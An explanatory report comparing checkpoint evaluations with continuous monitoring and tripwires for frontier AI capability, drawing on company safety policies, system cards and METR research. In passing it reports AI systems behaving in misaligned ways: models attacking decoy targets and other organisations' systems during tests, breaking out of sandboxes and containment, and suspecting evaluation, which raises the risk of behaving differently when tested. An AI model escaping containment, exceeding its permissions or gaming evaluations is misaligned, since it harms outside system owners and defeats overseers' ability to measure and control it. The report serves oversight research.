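# Continuous capability monitoring versus checkpoint-based evaluation of frontier AI

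## What is being compared, and why the question arises

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They do most of this testing at set points, especially before release, and a full round of capability tests at one of these points is called a checkpoint evaluation. Some researchers, and lately some of the companies, also want continuous monitoring, which means frequently or constantly tracking what a model can do, or the work that produces it, between full rounds.

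The case for continuous monitoring is that a test result describes a model as it was on the day of the test. A result a few months old is still a fair guide when capabilities improve slowly. But when they can improve a lot in a few weeks, a developer may be running a model whose abilities nobody has measured, and a thief may be copying such a model.

### The life of one model

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document released with the model, describes how the model was developed. In pretraining, a long first training run, the model learned from a very large body of text that included web pages, other datasets and synthetic data written by other models. Post-training then turned it into an assistant with the behaviour Anthropic wanted. Anthropic saved snapshots, or copies of the model, at various points. It also had a "helpful-only" version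 without safeguards, which is useful because testers can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have carried it out.

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. The review, which Anthropic had not done for any earlier model, was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic released an early version internally on 24 February. Testing then showed a large increase in hacking ability. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

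The period that began on 24 February is internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines this as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet in operation. Internal versions often lack the safeguards in customer versions. They may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the companies building the most advanced systems will use them internally before deploying them anywhere else.

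*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, argues that a test just before release comes too late for risks that arise earlier. Before then, someone can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, or the model itself can misbehave during training or internal work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which assesses frontier models from outside the companies, asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use.

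The table sets out the usual stages, with the place of each kind of reading.

| Stage | What can change ability | Where a checkpoint evaluation falls | What continuous monitoring would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More computation, better data, better methods | Sometimes on a snapshot partway through | A short set of tests on successive snapshots; the resources going into the run |
| Post-training | Further training on particular skills | On a late snapshot, close to the release candidate | The same short tests, snapshot by snapshot |
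| Internal deployment | Newer snapshots, new tools and permissions | Sometimes before wide internal use | Tests on the versions staff are using; how much development work AI does |
| Release | Little, if the tested version is the released one | The main full round | Little that the full round does not supply |
| Later updates | More post-training, better tools | When the developer judges the change large enough | The short tests on each update |

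In practice the two columns on the right overlap. Anthropic's slower tests of Mythos Preview's biological abilities, in which experts probed the model or used it on realistic tasks, took too long to run on the final version. The company ran them on an earlier snapshot instead, then compared the two versions' scores on quick automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. So a checkpoint evaluation can already depend on a small amount of monitoring. Those who favour the continuous approach want such quick tests to be run regularly, including while the company is using the model internally.

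### Thresholds, elicitation and effective compute

Test results matter because companies' safety policies attach consequences to them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found such thresholds in nine.

Some capability thresholds apply before a model is released. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its policy, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. The policy requires safeguards for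 a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A company that tested for this capability only at release would discover the requirement after it had already breached it.

The score depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. In the automated biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model various tools, rewrote its prompts after studying failures, and used the version without safeguards when refusals interfered. It then reported the highest score from any snapshot. Even so, the company acknowledged finding oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. A short test that runs every week will probably get less of this care, so a low score on it is weaker evidence that the model lacks an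 ability. A rise from one week to the next under the same conditions can still be informative.

Effective compute accounts for improvements in training methods by measuring how much computation older methods would need for the same result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the computation, used with algorithms three times as efficient, amounts to nine times the effective compute.

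The policy uses that example to explain one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research. If a ninefold increase is a normal year's progress, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, or roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This is a much stronger condition than doubling each researcher's output, which would not necessarily double progress. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if it saw or expected such a doubling, if the automation of research plausibly accounted for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration. It would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost.

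AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up that is due to AI doing the work, and it is hard to isolate. Mythos Preview's gains over earlier models were larger than the previous trend suggested. Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

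### Ability, process and conduct

"Monitoring" covers several activities that are easily confused. Monitoring a model's ability means testing what it can do when testers try to elicit that ability. Monitoring the development process means tracking how much of the work AI does, how quickly experiments are finished, and what computation is used for. Monitoring conduct means observing what the model does while it works.

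The last of these is already common. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) to check a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and to stop it. It does this both for its internal models and for Astra when customers use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "continuous monitoring" to mean watching AI agents in this way.

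A model's conduct is a poor guide to its ability. OpenAI set up a simulated version of a hacking test, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and weaker model than Astra, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Someone watching only for misconduct would have found Astra better behaved, even though it is the more dangerous hacker. These are OpenAI's own results from a simulation, so they may not carry over to ordinary use.

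A model's ability can also improve sharply without a change in process, for example when the company spends more on computation but AI does no more of the research than before. This report compares checkpoint evaluation and continuous monitoring as ways to track ability and process. It covers conduct monitoring, which is mainly a safeguard, only where it bears on either of them.

### Why AI's part in building AI sharpens the question

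AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do some of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues divide that work into coming up with research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers doing everything.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a company partway along this path, where Claude writes most of the new code. Some of that work directly affects training. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the cause, an obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Claude is also good at speeding up the code that trains a small model, though Anthropic cautions against treating those results as real-world training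 speed-ups. AI-written text also serves as training material, as with the synthetic data used to train Mythos Preview.

A fixed schedule can miss such improvements because it usually requires testing only after a large new training run or before a release. Suppose a rule requires a full round of tests whenever training compute triples. If a company's methods become three times as efficient while its training compute stays the same, its effective compute triples without triggering the tests.

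Better training code improves an existing model only if someone uses it in a further training run. That run can be another round of post-training, which can itself be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions large runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for future versions of the same model. Better tools can extend what a model does without any training. A rule that counted effective compute would account for more of these improvements than one that counted raw computation, provided the company measured its own efficiency correctly, but it would still leave out those that come from tools.

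None of this establishes that AI is advancing rapidly between tests. Speeding up one part of a process often moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has become one. Chan and colleagues note that limited computation and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could also slow progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that existing evidence, including benchmark tests, was insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Most of what the public knows comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

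### The positions, and where they part

Most developers with published safety policies rely on full rounds of testing at set points. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of tests in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed. It favours earlier testing and better forecasts of the next model's capabilities.

A further step would be rolling evaluation, in which a smaller set of tests is repeated on a short, regular schedule, combined with tripwires, which are results set in advance at which someone must take a specified action. Anthropic leans slightly in this direction in its policy, which allows that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with lighter duties attached, may be sensible for automated research. Chan and colleagues, like CSET, want better measurement of the development process. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for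 embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access to a company's staff, systems and internal data. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have both committed to hosting them.

A company could do all of this at once. METR criticizes pre-release testing but still calls it "likely a necessary measure". The disagreement is over how much to rely on each part, and it depends on five points.

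The most basic question is how far capability can move between two tests, because if it moves little, there is little for continuous monitoring to detect. The second is what the proposed signals measure. AI-written code is easy to count, but Anthropic itself warns that lines of code reflect quantity over quality. The third is whether the signals can be gamed, either by a company that reports its own figures or by a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it. The fourth is how much work monitoring requires. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessment takes time and resources on both sides and may slow or displace other work.

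It is also unclear whether a regulator could see these readings and act on them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that policymakers are ill-equipped even to measure the risks because they lack visibility into what companies run internally. More data alone would not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on productivity and on the use of AI in their research, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a value of those figures at which limits would apply. Anthropic's doubling threshold concerns the overall rate of progress, so someone would still have to work out which measure to use and what value of it corresponds to the threshold.

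## The case for testing at set points

A checkpoint evaluation tests whether one model has any of the abilities that its developer has already listed as calling for stronger safeguards. Because only one model is involved, testers can study it slowly, and the developer can hold it back until they finish.

### How a checkpoint evaluation works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how large developers carry out these tests. The forum is an industry body, so this is the developers' own view of good practice, and many of the steps are optional, worded as what a developer "may" do.

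Developers first choose which models to test. A developer with many research groups may exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation from the full assessment, unless they are specialised in a worrying way, such as being trained mainly on biological sequences. For larger runs, research and assessment staff look for signs of a big jump in ability, such as a major launch in the company's best product line or the discovery of a much more efficient training method.

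Ideally, testers work on the version of the model that customers will get. That version often arrives late, so some developers test a nearby snapshot and check it against the final model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The forum said in 2025 that this technique was not yet reliable, and that developers therefore made cautious assumptions about what later snapshots might be able to do.

The tests become slower and more realistic as a model looks more dangerous. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release. It consists mostly of automated benchmarks and takes a few days. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can usually stop there.

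A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Experts first identify what currently stops people from causing severe harm. They might conclude that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills. Testers then check whether the model can supply the missing skill. If it can, the developer may go on to a threat simulation, which acts out a long stretch of an attack using harmless stand-ins. One group of novices might attempt the task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their success rates would show how much the model helps.

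In the more demanding tests, elicitation has to match what a real attacker could manage. A well-funded group might retrain a stolen model to remove its safety training, while an amateur would rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Testers also have to work out why a model failed, because a failure caused by a badly written prompt or a broken tool is easy to fix and is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

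Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgment. In biology, developers often use human experts as the reference point. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key tasks, the developer can conclude that the bottleneck remains. The forum acknowledges that this assumes the danger becomes unacceptable only near expert level.

Finally, someone decides what to do. The forum recommends that this person or group be separate from the people who run the tests, so that the testers are not under direct pressure from the project. The decision-maker needs the authority to stop a release or a training run and takes formal responsibility for any remaining risk. The developer then usually publishes its findings in a system card.

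### When a developer has to test

The early safety policies tied testing to growth in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months, to allow for improvements in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and tools. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every twofold increase. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the three-month interval to six months of fine-tuning.

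An advantage of a compute trigger over a calendar is that tests automatically come sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, it quadruples in about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, it would quadruple in less than four. Under OpenAI's twofold rule, the interval between tests would shrink from just under four months to just under two. A six-month rule would still allow six months between tests, during which the model would improve as much as it previously did in a year.

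Later frameworks, including OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which METR compared in December 2025, have no equivalent of the old twofold and sixfold rules. In OpenAI's framework, the deadline for safeguards depends on the level of danger. A model with "High" capability needs deployment safeguards before release, but suitable security must be in place during development. For "Critical" capability, as with Astra, the deadline falls during development. Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. These levels cover deliberate misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

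Much now depends on how a developer judges whether a model is new or improved enough to need a full round of testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers may still decide in advance how much improvement, or how much time, should trigger deeper tests, no matter how safe the model seems.

Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy introduced periodic Risk Reports. A Risk Report is still an assessment at a set point, but it covers the company's models together, so Anthropic can produce one without waiting for a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the report covers two successors to Claude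 Mythos 5, and staff were already using the more capable one heavily.

### What a fixed point makes possible

The most basic advantage is that the model stays the same while people study it. If a score rises between two snapshots, the cause may be training, a better prompt, or a change in the tools. With one snapshot, testers can vary the prompt and repeat the test until they know the cause. They can also write down their questions and scoring rules before they begin, which makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the results. The forum adds that setting these in advance is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it.

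Fixed tests also make models easier to compare. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 1,829 published software flaws, and they rediscovered 89.6% and 81.3% respectively, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Other organisations can also examine the same model, and the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2 before release. However, their results are reliable only if the model behaves under test as it does in use, and suspicions of being in an evaluation appeared more often in its outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model.

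Time matters most when the test involves people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a trial in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In the other scenario, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

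Those figures alone suggest a worrying amount of help, but graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. An automated quiz would have measured the model's knowledge of biology, but it would hardly have shown that experts could work much faster with the model and still produce plans that graders thought barely workable.

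Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but he is not convinced that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. He also wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed the threshold. This weakens the case for set points, because a careful trial gives decision-makers much less guidance if nobody has decided beforehand what counts as a bad result. The forum also points out that threat simulations are too expensive to run on every model. It suggests that they may work better as periodic studies of overall risk, separate from any release, in which case most checkpoint evaluations would not include the deepest tests.

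Testing before release also gives a company more control. It can refuse to ship the model, add safeguards or limit access to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also knows who is responsible for the decision. After release, the company can still restrict access, but customers may already have used the model to do harm.

The value of this control depends on the danger. Someone with few resources who wants to misuse a model generally has to wait until the company releases it widely, so a test shortly before release can be early enough. The forum accepts that theft and harm done by the model itself can happen sooner, and adds that a model able to deceive testers could undermine the assessment.

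### The finding on AI research for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, shows how a developer reaches a verdict and how hard this is when the threshold concerns the company's rate of progress.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it can replace the company's research staff or if the pace of progress doubles. Anthropic updated the threshold between its last two Risk Reports, so verdicts from before and after August may not be based on exactly the same standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the required doubling as "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", so a brief one would not be enough.

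Anthropic concluded that, at AI research, Opus 5.5 was about as good as or slightly better than Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. It judged Opus 5.5 far from replacing its scientists and engineers. It also reported that its internal measures did not show the doubling in the pace of progress, and that outside testing was consistent with this.

METR (2026) did some of that outside testing. It had access to the model for 10 business days and gave it five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

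METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. The evaluation was therefore a useful second assessment of the model's abilities, but a much weaker check on the verdict about thresholds.

Testing Opus 5.5, which came out at the end of the summer, also could not show how quickly Anthropic had made progress over those months. METR could measure how well the model did research tasks by giving it some, but measuring the company's progress required information about its experiments, staff and spending. This part of the verdict therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's measurements of itself.

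The estimate was already fairly close to the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figure in the Opus 5.5 card as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI.) In the policy's example, a year at 1.5 times the normal pace would bring a 27-fold increase in effective compute, well short of the 81-fold increase at the threshold. But "at least 1.5" does not rule out a speed-up of two, which would reach the threshold. To rule out a crossing, Anthropic also had to be confident about how much of the speed-up was due to AI and whether it would last.

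Later figures were higher. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of about 1.7 from the system card for a Claude Haiku model, and METR later arrived at about 1.9 after a longer investigation inside the company. These figures may not all measure the same thing, so the increase is only suggestive, but they give no reason to think the margin was growing.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it again decided that the threshold for AI research had not been reached. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz disputed the decision, although he accepted the company's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment. Anthropic itself seems to have thought the threshold was near. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal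 capacity, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

### Can one verdict cover the next model?

A critic of set points can object that developers use a verdict on one model to clear later ones. A full assessment is slow and new models arrive quickly, so developers are strongly tempted to show that a new model resembles the last one instead of assessing it in full.

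Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards assess a model by comparing it with another. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In June, Anthropic ruled out that Claude Sonnet 5 had crossed the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, but judged separately that Opus 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's staff.

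The reasoning about Sonnet 5 is sound, provided the tests cover the right abilities. If a stronger model is below the threshold, a weaker one should be too. Comparisons are riskier when the new model is slightly better, because small improvements compound. Five successive improvements of 10% would make the last model 61% better than the starting point, even though no single comparison looked alarming.

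A comparison also carries over any mistake in the original verdict. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating and saw no new concerning properties in Opus 5. In August, it raised a related rating in its Risk Report from "very low" to "low", SC Media reported. That rating covers the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, and Anthropic raised it after incidents in which its models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. These ratings concern conduct, but a verdict on ability could go wrong in the same way. If testers had failed to elicit Mythos 5's full abilities, the verdict on every model that Anthropic cleared by comparison with it would be in doubt too.

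Defenders of set points can reply that a well-designed evaluation allows for this. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave room for better prompts and tools, which often appear soon after a release, or to treat a result as valid only for a limited time. Developers can also say in advance when they will test again. In practice, the set points are not very far apart. Anthropic published at least seven system cards between late May and early November 2026, more than one a month, and its August Risk Report covered models it had not released.

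Those frequent cards are less reassuring because some covered models weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff were already using. Even if a company tests its released models every month, its most capable model can go unexamined for longer than that. Risk Reports and reviews before internal deployment address this problem better than release tests do, as long as they include fresh tests of that model.

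Whether a safety margin is enough depends mainly on how close the model is to the threshold. The forum makes this point about benchmark comparisons. When a model is far below a threshold, a modest improvement matters little, because the model would still be below it even if the measurement error were large. Near the threshold, a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect meaningful progress towards it, and the comparison becomes unreliable.

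By that standard, Anthropic had more reason to rely on comparison in biology than in AI research. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the biological tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. The estimates for AI research were between 1.5 and 2 and seemed to be rising. With so little margin left, a finding from September was poor evidence about a model in November, so Anthropic needed to measure its rate of progress again.

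A developer in that position can also apply the stronger safeguards before it is sure they are necessary. The forum describes companies adding safeguards that would be sufficient for any likely result, then continuing their detailed tests while a limited group uses the model. This has a drawback if the model turns out to be safer than they feared, but they don't have to wait for a precise answer before adding safeguards.

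## The case for rolling evaluations and tripwires

METR argued in January 2025 that AI testing should not concentrate on the moment of release. Testing before sale is standard for cars, toys and medicines because their main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can also harm people who never use it, and can do so before anyone outside the company has access. METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were closer parallels, since the people who work on them have to take strong security measures long before they deploy anything.

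Theft is the hardest to undo of the risks METR named. A company can end the risks from selling a model or using it internally by stopping those uses. But once the company has trained the model, a thief can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model), even if the company does no further training. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast their next model's capabilities and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle.

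This argument supports testing earlier but not necessarily testing often, because a single full round before wide internal use would meet METR's minimum request. The case for repeated tests also depends on how quickly the models used by staff change. METR later identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A full test of the first model would have been a poor guide to the third.

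In 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was still testing also caused trouble outside the company when they reached other organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacking incidents that year involving autonomous AI agents, which METR investigated separately from its work on Anthropic.

These incidents support METR's claim that a model can affect outsiders before release, and a test just before release would have come too late to prevent them. Their implications for how often to test are less clear. OpenAI was already testing the models when they got out. The immediate failure was in containment, the barriers that keep a model under test away from other people's machines. More tests behind the same barriers would have given the models more chances to escape. Measuring their hacking ability earlier could have helped, but only if it had led someone to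 strengthen the barriers before the riskier tests began.

### If-then commitments

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of tying an action to a test result in advance. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with the developer delaying release or further development if necessary. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

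Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that could not meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive could still accept this commitment, because those who expect them late or never would expect to pay for little more than the tests.

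Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets out criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities. The capability should pose a plausible threat and be one that might emerge fairly soon. It should carry a real chance of causing losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of causing losses above $10 billion. The safeguards against it should be difficult enough to need preparation, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away. Its description should be precise enough to design a demanding test from. He proposes six candidates: two involving chemical and biological weapons, two involving hacking, one involving persuasion and one involving AI research.

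Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean the dangerous ability itself, so his tripwires are similar to the capability thresholds in companies' policies. In a rolling evaluation, the developer chooses a test result below the capability threshold as the tripwire.

### How to build a tripwire

The first step is to choose a proxy, a quick and inexpensive test that stands in for a slow one. In Karnofsky's weapons example, researchers would ideally give novices a model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody should run that experiment. A threat simulation with a harmless organism comes close, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have human experts advise novices over a messaging service, then turn the hardest questions from those conversations into an automated test that can be run on a model every week.

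Next, the developer has to calibrate the proxy by running both the quick test and the full test on models of different strengths. If every model that scored below 50 on the quick test also failed the full one, a score of 40 is reassuring. Calibration matters most near the score at which models start to pass the full test, but until one passes, the developer has to guess what that score is.

The tripwire should then sit below the estimated danger level by some margin. Karnofsky calls this a "buffer" and notes that some companies' commitments already include one. The size of the margin depends on how much the model could improve before anyone has responded:

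margin = weekly improvement × (weeks between readings + weeks for the full test + weeks to add safeguards) + allowance for measurement error

Suppose the danger level is 70 on the quick test and scores are rising by two points a week. If the developer takes weekly readings, needs two weeks to run the full test and needs another week to add safeguards, the model could gain eight points between its last reading below the tripwire and the safeguards being ready. Adding four points for measurement error puts the tripwire at 58. With a reading only every 13 weeks, the margin grows to 36 points and the tripwire drops to 34. Many harmless models would score above 34, so one benefit of frequent readings is that the developer can set the tripwire closer to the danger level.

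The schedule also has to be fixed in advance, or a team facing a deadline can postpone a test that might give an unwelcome result. It might require a test every week and another whenever staff get a new model snapshot or a powerful new tool.

The last step is to name the action and the person who must take it. For instance, a company could require its head of security to restrict access to the snapshot within a day and order the full test. This is stricter than many proposals that use similar language. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, suggests concrete triggers, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But those triggers would lead policymakers to revise their assumptions, without requiring anyone to restrict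 a model.

Companies can also ignore a tripwire if nothing forces them to comply. Karnofsky expects that they will eventually abandon voluntary commitments in the face of large commercial opportunities, and he thinks regulation will be necessary. He also accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause, in case a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model.

### Delay and false alarms

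If a company tests every T months, and a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any time between tests, the crossing goes unseen for T/2 months on average, and for almost T months if it happens just after a test. Running the test and analysing the results adds to the delay.

More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. The table assumes that each reading has a 5% chance of setting off the tripwire by mistake, and that errors are independent across readings.

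| Time between readings | Average delay before a reading | False alarms a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 months | 0.1 | 10% |
| Three months | 6 to 7 weeks | 0.2 | 19% |
| One month | About 2 weeks | 0.6 | 46% |
| One week | 3.5 days | 2.6 | 93% |

The figures in the last row are 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 and 1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93. A company that checks its tripwire weekly should therefore expect a false alarm in most years. If each alarm stopped training for two weeks, staff would soon have good reason to want a higher tripwire.

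In practice the readings would not be fully independent, because the company would reuse many of the same questions on similar snapshots. The average would still be 2.6 false alarms a year, but they would cluster. In the extreme case, a flaw in the test would affect either every reading in a year or none, so there would be a 5% chance that every reading that year was a false alarm and a 95% chance that none was.

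One obvious remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If the readings were independent, false double alarms would occur about 0.13 times a year, and waiting for the second alarm would delay action by a week. But a second reading offers little protection if a badly written question caused the first alarm and is still in the test.

Frequent testing can also partly compensate for a weak test. If a weekly test detects a real crossing only half the time, it will miss the crossing once, on average, before detecting it, so the average delay is about ten and a half days. Even a perfect quarterly test would take more than six weeks on average. But this holds only if the misses are due to chance. If the test contains no task that draws on the new ability, it will miss the crossing every week.

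Sarma and colleagues argue that even yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several imperfect indicators in real time, including METR's time horizons.

### The ceiling of METR's task suite

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, METR mostly hires skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating task length to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

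To locate that point, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running short of sufficiently hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that one task more or less could have moved it to eight or 20. The estimates also depended on the choice of statistical model, and METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

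METR could establish only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Tokenfeed, a minor news site, reported an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and counted only five very long tasks among the suite's 228. In May, METR added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

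Suppose a company had set a tripwire at 16 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was below it, but the interval extended to about four times that level. The interval for Mythos Preview also included values above and below 16 hours. A cautious company would have treated both models as having crossed the tripwire, while a company eager to continue could have used the same intervals to argue that neither clearly had.

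The suite measures a trend over several years more reliably than one model's level at one moment, which is what a tripwire depends on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

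The margin between a tripwire and the dangerous capability is also awkward to set. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that set its tripwire at a tenth of the dangerous time horizon could therefore get much more or much less warning than it expected, depending on how long that horizon is.

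The suite is also too slow for weekly use. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation take about a day in theory, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to set up access, choose suitable tools, repair broken tasks and check for cheating. It has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every important model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the tracker's last recorded update in early October was still the one from 8 May. A company could test its own models faster, but it would still have to repair the tasks and check the results.

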